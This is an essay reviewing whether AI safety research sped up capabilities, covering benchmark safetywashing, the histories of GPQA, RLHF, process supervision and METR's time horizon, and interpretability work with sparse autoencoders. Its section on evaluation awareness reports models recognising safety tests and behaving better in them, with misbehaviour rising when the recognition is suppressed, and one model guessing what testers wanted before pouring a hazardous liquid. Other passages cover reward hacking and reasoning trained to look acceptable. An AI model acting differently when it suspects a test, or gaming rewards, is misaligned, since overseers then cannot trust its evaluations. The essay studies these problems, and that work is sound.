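Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability work is labeled as safety work: a safety team or a well-known safety researcher did it, a company wants good publicity, or a researcher wants a grant. In their one clear example of misuse, Google DeepMind reported accuracy on BBQ questions whose answers are plain from the text as a safety result for its Gemma models, although BBQ's creators included those questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. The correlations show how easily a capability gain could pass for a safety gain, but not how often this has happened or how much research it has misdirected.

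Interviews with benchmark developers give a little evidence about the effect on decisions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those in industry said they didn't rely on published benchmarks to check the safety of their own products. Instead, they used testers who tried to provoke failures, logs of real conversations, and user complaints. Four of the five had never updated their benchmarks after publication and didn't plan to. One said he had lost the incentive because he didn't know whether anyone was using his benchmark.

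Five people, mostly from the researchers' own networks, can't represent the industry. If their experience is common, though, poor benchmarks may do less damage to companies' internal decisions than to academic research and public claims. Outsiders often have only the published scores, and an academic may spend months improving a score that product teams don't look at.

### Models that recognise a test

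All of these statistics depend on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. A model that can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently in it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

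Anthropic's researchers then used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. This only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, but measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. The true rate may differ from 8%, because interfering with a model's internal activity can have side effects. Still, the result shows that 0% was a poor guide to how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

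Outside observers disagreed about how much of the model's improvement was real. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to awareness of being tested. The blogger thezvi replied in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use and that had nothing to reveal them as tests. Both could be right, since a model can become safer by less than its test results suggest.

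The problem soon affected what Anthropic published. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's public report on the model's testing. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment for a similar reason. More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 comments on being tested more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though the effect on its behaviour had so far been modest.

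Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had small effects at most. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. However, it may have been most suspicious when the danger was most obvious. In one case, a model guessed that it was being tested and that refusing might be correct, but decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

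Evaluation awareness could also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might misbehave because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Awareness is also difficult to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that the term covers several abilities.

Test recognition could also distort the correlation with capabilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests. More capable models might then get better safety scores partly because they recognise more of the tests, and the correlation would look the same as if safety improved with capability. Anthropic could investigate this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it had access to the model's internal activity, which outside researchers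 usually don't have for the leading commercial models.

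## Histories of safety work that advanced capabilities

Dated documents can sometimes show why researchers built a test or a method and what other people later did with it, which correlations between scores can't. Four pieces of safety work have enough of these documents to trace their histories: a set of science questions, a way of training models on human judgements, a way of grading models' reasoning, and a measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle. All four came to be used routinely to build better models or track their progress.

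### GPQA

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, chemistry and physics wrote in 2023. According to AI Radar's *GPQA*, people with a PhD in the question's field answer about 65% correctly, while those with PhDs in neighbouring fields get about 34%, even with time to search the web. Guessing would give 25%.

The catalogue LabIndex lists the benchmark's original purpose as scalable oversight experiments. The gap in accuracy between experts and non-experts makes these experiments possible. A non-expert plays a future human supervisor and questions an AI model that knows more. If the supervision method works, the non-expert's accuracy should rise from 34% towards the experts' 65%, even when the model argues for a wrong answer.

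GPQA's questions also suited people with no interest in supervision, because they were hard, difficult to look up and easy to mark. In March 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* listed GPQA first among the tests on which its new model had the best results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3 Models, Highlighting Opus and Its Near-Human Capabilities* (2024) reported scores of 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus and 35.7% for GPT-4. By June, Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* counted GPQA among "industry-standard benchmarks". In September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI called GPQA a "difficult intelligence benchmark" and reported that o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's 198 hardest questions, outscoring the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited.

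GPQA Diamond is now nearly useless for comparing the best models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer tests new models on it. LabIndex cites an estimated ceiling of about 95%, because some questions are faulty. Scores above that mean either the estimate is too low or models have started to match wrong answers in the key.

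This is weak evidence that GPQA made models more capable. OpenAI attributed o1's improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning. The same announcement reported large gains in school mathematics and programming contests, so the company would have had plenty of impressive results without GPQA. Developers may have trained with GPQA in mind, but their launch documents don't show it.

GPQA isn't a clear case of safetywashing either. Its scores correlate strongly with general capabilities, but it was meant for use in a safety experiment, not as a measure of safety, and companies presented their results as gains in reasoning and knowledge. The original experiment may even have become easier to run. In early 2024, GPT-4 scored about the same as a non-expert, so it would have been a poor stand-in for an AI that knows more than its supervisor. Current models know far more, although some may have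 seen the questions during training.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and somebody has to define that reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to express this task as a formula for the robot's sensors, and a rough formula may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. They connected this difficulty with concerns about misalignment between human values and the goals of AI systems. They also wrote that solving it could extend the reach of machine learning generally, so they had the benefit to capabilities in mind from the start.

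In their method, a person watches two clips of a model's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If the reward it assigns to the two clips adds up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

*P* = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

If the predicted rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the reward model gives a 73% probability that the person will prefer the first. If the person picks the second, training adjusts the reward model to give that choice a higher probability. Meanwhile, the main model learns to maximize the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

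Christiano and colleagues cited more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or preferences. They made the idea work with deep neural networks and on much harder tasks.

In 2019, OpenAI finished its first project training language models with the method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some of its members went on to apply it, which led to InstructGPT in 2022. ChatGPT followed that November, using a model trained to hold conversations. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

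### The dispute over RLHF

Christiano defended the research on RLHF in 2023. He argued that it mattered little to companies' profits while he was working on it, and that somebody else would certainly have developed it as it came to matter more. He also thought that training on good examples worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on training language models, had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

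Christiano also argued that safety researchers had to get RLHF working before they could study more ambitious proposals or see how RLHF failed. Like RLHF, those proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, train a model on expensive human judgements. He added that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and that each project needs its own argument.

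Critics thought he greatly underestimated RLHF's effect on deployment and investment. One argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The same critic questioned whether commercial labs would have developed RLHF anyway, saying that they had been slow to do so and that the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined. The critic also remembered RLHF researchers saying earlier that the work probably wouldn't happen without them.

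Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation. He thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, soon provided a rough test of that claim. It became notorious for hostile replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF, and the critic thought it showed what ChatGPT would have been like without RLHF. If the guess was right, Bing is the closest available comparison. But the chatbot also searched the web, where users planted text to provoke it. Other models without RLHF had avoided some of its faults, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

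Christiano and the critic were closer on the numbers than their tone suggested. Once the critic explained that the $10 billion was a share of $200 billion to $500 billion in total AI investment, or 2% to 5%, Christiano said he could probably agree. He guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Neither estimate rests on much data. Both are for the whole release, so the share due to RLHF must be smaller.

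Safety researchers built this method and carried it into OpenAI's products, a much stronger causal link than anything in GPQA's history. How long this would have taken without them is a guess, but the older papers suggest that someone else would have used the idea before long.

The two parts of Christiano's defence are also in tension. If RLHF was bound to arrive soon, safety researchers could have waited and studied someone else's version. His answer was that an early start let them move on to the next problem while RLHF still had little commercial value. In hindsight, much of that head start went unused because, as he conceded, most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those methods turned out to need.

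### Process supervision

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its solution, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gave a safety reason for preferring process supervision. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might learn to push them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later change in their tastes can't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

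"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on worked solutions (process supervision) improved a model's reasoning on primary-school maths problems but had little effect on its score. Without a reward model, 22.3% of answers were wrong with feedback on worked solutions and 23.5% with feedback on final answers only. Among the correct answers, the reasoning contained a mistake in 11.4% and 19.8% of cases, respectively.

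OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) then reported a large gain in accuracy as well. OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step of a solution was right. The model multiplied these probabilities to score the solution, so steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 gave a score of 0.34. For each problem, another model wrote many solutions and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. The chosen answer was right for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On newer exam questions in maths and science, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

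OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented process supervision as good news for safety. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. OpenAI wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, meaning that it improved performance. The paper also described an "important alignment benefit", because the method trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse.

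The experiment tested only the first of these claims, by measuring the percentage of correct answers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions out of the training, and used the step labels only to choose among its attempts. The claim about training a model to reason acceptably was therefore a prediction about a later use of the labels. The prediction was reasonable given the 2022 results, but a reader of the announcement could easily have taken it for a finding.

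*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a method that makes models both safer and better would be very welcome, since companies would adopt it without pressure, but it accepts that safetywashing is a real concern.

Process supervision's contribution to later reasoning models is uncertain. Lightman belonged to OpenAI's MathGen team. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, people consider that team instrumental to the company's reasoning models. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* also identifies him as one of the researchers behind o1. This is good evidence that the people and their experience carried over, but weaker evidence that the method did, because OpenAI's announcement of o1 doesn't explain whether training rewarded individual steps or only final answers.

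The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 without process supervision. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek tried the method early in development and gave up because steps were hard to define outside mathematics and hard to judge, and because the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model (reward hacking). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes similar trouble with a reward model for helpfulness. An early version of R1 used fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

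Reasoning models don't require process supervision, but it is unclear whether o1 would have arrived as early without it, particularly since DeepSeek released R1 after OpenAI had shown with o1 that such models were possible.

In 2023, OpenAI said that training would have the safety benefit of making a model's reasoning more acceptable to people. Its argument had changed by the launch of o1, when it said it could not train the model's chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users, because it might want to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because rewarding correct algebra is different from rewarding reasoning that pleases users. But with o1, OpenAI recognised a danger it had left out of the 2023 announcement, that a model trained to make its reasoning acceptable may learn to write reasoning that merely looks fine.

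### METR's time horizon

METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it. People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has roughly the form

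*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

David Rein, who worked on both GPQA and the time horizon, said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR measures the time horizon to learn how close AI systems are to doing most AI research. If they could, progress might become so fast that one organisation gained enormous power, or that developers' safety checks stopped working. But Rein also said that the project set out to find a single scale for AI progress over many years. People who cite the time horizon as a marker of progress are therefore using it much as its creators intended.

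People often read too much into METR's time-horizon measure. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained about readers who overstate its precision. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

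Developers could also have started optimizing their models for the measure. The METR note points out that developers can turn any automatically graded task into a training exercise. Some of METR's tasks are private, but a company could write similar ones.

The dates allow a rough check of whether publishing the time horizon sped up progress. METR published it in March 2025. Rein recalled that by December 2024 the team had already seen horizons double every four months among that year's models, compared with every seven months since 2019. In the nine months after publication, according to the METR note, horizons grew about sixfold, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Given the wide error bars, that isn't clearly faster than the four-month rate. This comparison couldn't detect a small effect from publication, but the main acceleration came before anyone outside METR had the measure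 to aim at.

Some newer tests give developers a target to optimize for. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends benchmarks without a human ceiling. One of its examples scores AI systems on how well they train other models, which is close to the ability METR worries about most.

### Telling acceleration from adoption

Commercial use doesn't prove that any of this research was a mistake. A model that does what people ask is easier to sell and may also be easier to control. These histories also can't show what would have happened if safety researchers had left the subject alone.

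Speeding up capabilities and misdirecting research are different faults. A project might make powerful AI arrive a week sooner and still be the best safety research available, or it might waste ten years without affecting capabilities.

The most useful evidence that safety work sped up capabilities would be how close other people were to the same result. If a rival would have had RLHF working by the end of 2023, OpenAI's safety researchers brought it forward by a year or two. A company could also train the same model with and without a method to measure how much the method improves capabilities.

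| Case | Evidence that it sped up capabilities | Evidence that companies merely adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Developers changed their training to raise GPQA scores, and their models improved on other tests too | Models improved just as fast on tests that no company advertised |
| RLHF | In 2022, labs without safety researchers had no plans for anything similar | A chatbot trained only on good examples wins as many users |
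| Process supervision | o1 becomes much worse without rewards for individual steps | o1's training rewarded only final answers |
| Time horizon | Developers built training tasks to lengthen their measured horizons | The trend stayed the same after METR published it |

Most of this evidence would have to come from the companies' own records. Only the last row has much public data, and that data leans towards adoption.

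Calling research misdirected implies that the same people could have chosen a better project. RLHF had at least one alternative. In 2017, Christiano considered testing the method with feedback from a computer program instead of people, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Using a program might have answered the research question while attracting less commercial interest, but it would have left open whether the method could cope with real people, who make mistakes and disagree.

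## Task comparisons that tested the reverse-engineering of neural networks

Comparing two methods on the same task gives some evidence of what researchers would have achieved with a different method, which a method's history can't show. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran such a comparison for the leading tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. A much simpler method performed better, and by the end of the year the team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely.

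### Breaking a network into parts

People don't choose the billions of numbers inside a language model by hand, and they don't know what most of them do. *Interpreting LM Parameters*, a 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual aim of interpretability research as reverse engineering, which requires breaking a network into simpler parts that people can study more or less separately. Under this framing, an explanation of a network is a list of its parts, with a readable description of each and of how they work together.

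Reverse-engineering appealed to safety researchers because a model that behaves well in every test might still be deceptive, and someone who could read all of its internal calculations could find out. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the old hope as reverse-engineering a model fully "so we can say for sure there's no deception there".

Single neurons turned out to be poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. The directions overlap a little, but this does limited harm if only a few concepts are active at once. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) treated superposition as the foundational problem to solve first,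 and admitted that its longer-term path to larger models had "often been obscure".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It takes the activity at one point in a language model, a list of numbers *x*, and calculates a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero:

*z* = *f*(*Ax* + *a*).

Each entry of *z* says how active one "feature" is. The matrix *A* and the list *a* are settings that the autoencoder learns, and *f* turns weak or negative values into zeros. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up the directions of the active features:

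*x̂* = *Dz* + *d*.

Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, and *d* is a constant. In a standard version, training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …).

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity in the features. A larger *λ* tends to produce fewer active features but a larger error.

Suppose *x* is only (3.1, 3.9), and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activating the first two at 3.1 and 3.9 rebuilds *x* perfectly. Activating only the third, at 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.02. If *λ* is 0.1, the loss is 0.70 for the perfect code and 0.52 for the single feature, so training favors the single feature. If *λ* is 0.001, the losses are 0.007 and 0.025, so training favors the perfect code.

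Real autoencoders are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), one model's activity has 2,304 numbers at each point, and the autoencoder has 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. After training, people or another AI model label a feature based on the texts that activate it most. Early studies found features for DNA sequences and legal language, and companies soon trained autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4.

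### Why better reconstruction was hard to interpret

Researchers now counted a new design as progress if it lowered either the error or the number of active features without raising the other. Google DeepMind later asked what a lower error meant if it was still well above zero, and how low it had to be before the features were useful. Researchers could not answer these questions because the true features of a real language model are unknown.

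Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing data with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example, and trained four leading autoencoder designs on the data. In the more realistic version, where some features are much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Rare features matter for safety because a model might plan to deceive someone only rarely.

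They also tested autoencoders on real language models after fixing some parts at random values or keeping them close to random. These did about as well as normal ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on how well the features could be explained and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a model's knowledge. The loosest version still allowed a good deal of learning, because each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which let it reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Even so, the scores of the two kinds of autoencoder were so close that a good score isn't enough to show that a normal one has found the model's real concepts.

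In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the standard tests and found two that shouldn't be used. At some settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder was trained further. When Chanin compared four similar designs, only seven of 34 measures separated them reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction was therefore easy to measure precisely, which may be one reason people kept trying to improve it.

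### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a different kind of test. They reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler methods couldn't.

The task was to detect from a model's internal activity whether a user was asking for something harmful. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The alternative probes could use only a few autoencoder features. Smith and colleagues expected these to do better on unfamiliar prompts. They reasoned that a probe with access to all the activity might pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and that restricting it to a few features that represented meaningful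 concepts would make it rely on the relevant ones.

The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts, and a held-out set contained another 1,014 of the same kind. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and used different tricks. Some harmful requests contained jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. The training prompts included other disguises, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contained.

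The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and held-back prompts, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

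The trouble arose partly because the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activity *x̂* instead of *x*, its score fell by only 0.002 on the held-back prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones.

### How much the result shows

The linear probe was almost perfect at the task, so the autoencoders could at best have come close to matching it. Smith and colleagues would have considered a close result encouraging.

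The autoencoders also helped the linear probe they were compared with, by revealing a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions. The team noticed this because one of the autoencoder features that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks. They fixed the data before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

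Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their prediction. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't produce a good short list of features for it. The autoencoder might also have missed the right concepts, or learned accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other results strengthened the case. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes in difficult conditions where the researchers expected autoencoders to help. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of simple methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly fooled the team at first, then disappeared once they looked hard for a strong simple method.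 This study isn't fully independent of the earlier work, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But other groups had poor results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and Apollo Research found that linear probes were better at detecting deception. In a study of biological misuse, however, autoencoder features had a small advantage.

Smith and colleagues were worried mainly that convincing successes were so hard to find for a supposedly major advance, and said that no single failure would have changed their minds. They cut back their work on autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them, though they still expected autoencoders to be useful in some situations.

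### The change of strategy

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It wrote that it had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and had made "significant tactical errors" by judging them on reconstruction and sparsity. Nanda said in a talk that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it asked what autoencoders could do.

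The team's new method starts with a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making very advanced AI go well. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and that gives an objective result. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only when those fail. Researchers can also follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally two weeks, after which they should find a task that tests whether they have learned anything. The team warns against pushing a proxy too far, for example by building a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying.

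Its main example is Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests. The North Star is to keep models from acting differently during tests, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. According to Google DeepMind, the best method was a steering vector, a direction that Anthropic found from one pair of prompts and subtracted while the model ran. Autoencoder features did no better, despite years of effort to find cleaner directions.

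But autoencoders had helped Anthropic to see the problem. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that features for fake or fictional content were much more active on alignment tests late in the final stage of training than early in it. This finding, and the fact that the model increasingly said it was being tested, led the team to concentrate on test recognition. More generally, Nanda says that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods are better once researchers know which concept they are looking for.

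The success of steering may also not extend to other models. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that when Anthropic steered a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, with both prompt pairs and autoencoder features, the model mentioned tests less often but its rate of misaligned behaviour hardly changed. Hua guesses that different training had made the model rely less on the thought of being tested, in which case steering would have had little hidden misbehaviour to reveal.

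### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the whole field, not just one tool, rests on the flawed assumption that an AI model works through mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that studying a network's smallest parts will work any better.

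Their most precise argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to use must leave out some of what a leading model does. Such a model takes up terabytes, and a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases, where accidents are most likely.

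They also point to a poor track record. One early technique highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, but a 2020 study found that the highlights hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2023, Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a large model did one narrow task, and the explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

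The compression argument works against a complete explanation that fits in one person's head, but less well against short answers to particular questions. An engineer can explain why a bridge failed without describing every bolt. Safety questions, though, are often about whether something is absent. To be sure that a model has no hidden plan, someone would have to rule one out everywhere in the network.

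Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several practical benefits, including better image classifiers and new language model designs. However, most of these are gains in capability, so they give little support to the argument that the research makes AI safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. This approach is similar to the steering that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it doesn't require a full list of the network's parts.

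### The case for understanding first

Four days after Google DeepMind announced its change of strategy, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows at once how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to differ a lot from today's, and argues that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

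A commenter on Google DeepMind's post also argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used, and that requiring useful results within ten years would have discouraged both. But these examples are both successes, and many scientists have followed their curiosity for decades without making comparable discoveries. A funder can't tell in advance which scientists will succeed. Google DeepMind accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time and wants it to continue as one of several approaches.

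Gao agrees that researchers need feedback but thinks they can get it without practical tasks. One of his measures replaces a network's real activity with the activity the written explanations predict, then checks how well the network still works. This avoids a serious weakness of reconstruction error, which stays the same however badly someone labels the features. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

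In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads, components with 64 channels each. Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The team trained new models whose parts have very few connections, so the result doesn't yet explain a model that anyone uses. Gao's next goal is a readable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

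One reader replied that a person could never keep every detail of a modern AI system in mind, and that "ambitious" researchers who settle for partial answers are in effect doing pragmatic work. Another argued that ambitious work could ultimately achieve more. If developers train a model against a simple detector, the model may learn to hide what the detector is meant to find, and methods based on a deeper understanding might be harder to fool.

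The main new result for the ambitious side in 2026 has come from Goodfire, whose researchers break up a network's parameters, the fixed numbers that determine its calculations. Autoencoders break up the activity those calculations produce. Goodfire's method looks for pieces that each do a small part of the network's calculation, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The announcement, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), calls the method "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The method addresses the complaint that autoencoders describe what a network represents without showing how it calculates. Comparing it with simple methods on a practical task would show whether it is useful.

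### Two scoreboards

A third group worries about how task-driven research will affect the field. In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for changing its behaviour. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, but under the pragmatic approach it competes with methods that don't study the internals at all. Yogesh expects researchers to keep whichever methods are best at changing behaviour and gradually stop checking the scoreboard for understanding.

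In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that trains Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic warned that nobody can tell which part of the activity produced which part of the text, and that the text could describe things that aren't there. The method might help a safety team find problems without explaining how the model works.

Google DeepMind had partly answered this objection in advance, because a proxy task can test understanding. In one task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues to discover it. Researchers can also predict what a change inside a model will do and check the result. But Yogesh is worried about which projects survive, and judging that would take more than one example. It would require a record of what interpretability teams worked on before and after the change of strategy.

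### The tool, the measure and the goal

The probe experiments are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to find a concept that researchers can already name and illustrate with examples. They provide little evidence about how well the tool discovers unknown concepts, a task in which it helped reveal that Claude recognized it was being tested. They provide even less evidence about whether networks have parts that people can understand, since a different tool might find them.

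The case against judging progress by reconstruction and sparsity is much stronger. Even if researchers had fully succeeded by that measure, and had halved the error with the same number of active features, they still wouldn't have known whether the features were real or what anyone could do with them. A comparison like the one on harmful requests needed only a few thousand prompts and a simple classifier, so a team could probably have run something similar at the start of 2024. Google DeepMind's team lost much of a year, but it found and published the mistake itself, and did so quickly compared with the decade that researchers spent on small changes to images.

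Complete reverse engineering passes the same test. If it succeeded, developers could check a model for deception directly, and few results in AI safety would be worth more. A critic therefore has to show that it was visibly unlikely to succeed or that too many people worked on it. Smith and colleagues suggest that too many people worked on autoencoders, but only as a guess. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the whole field was visibly unlikely to succeed. Gao's plan would test their compression argument fairly, and they would be right if a faithful explanation of GPT-1 turned out to be nearly as big as GPT-1 itself.

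## Researchers' testimony about early alignment theory

Most of the evidence about the value of early alignment theory comes from researchers, funders and critics describing what people tried and why. The theory was about machines that nobody had built, so researchers could not test it the way Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, by comparing them with a simpler method on real models.

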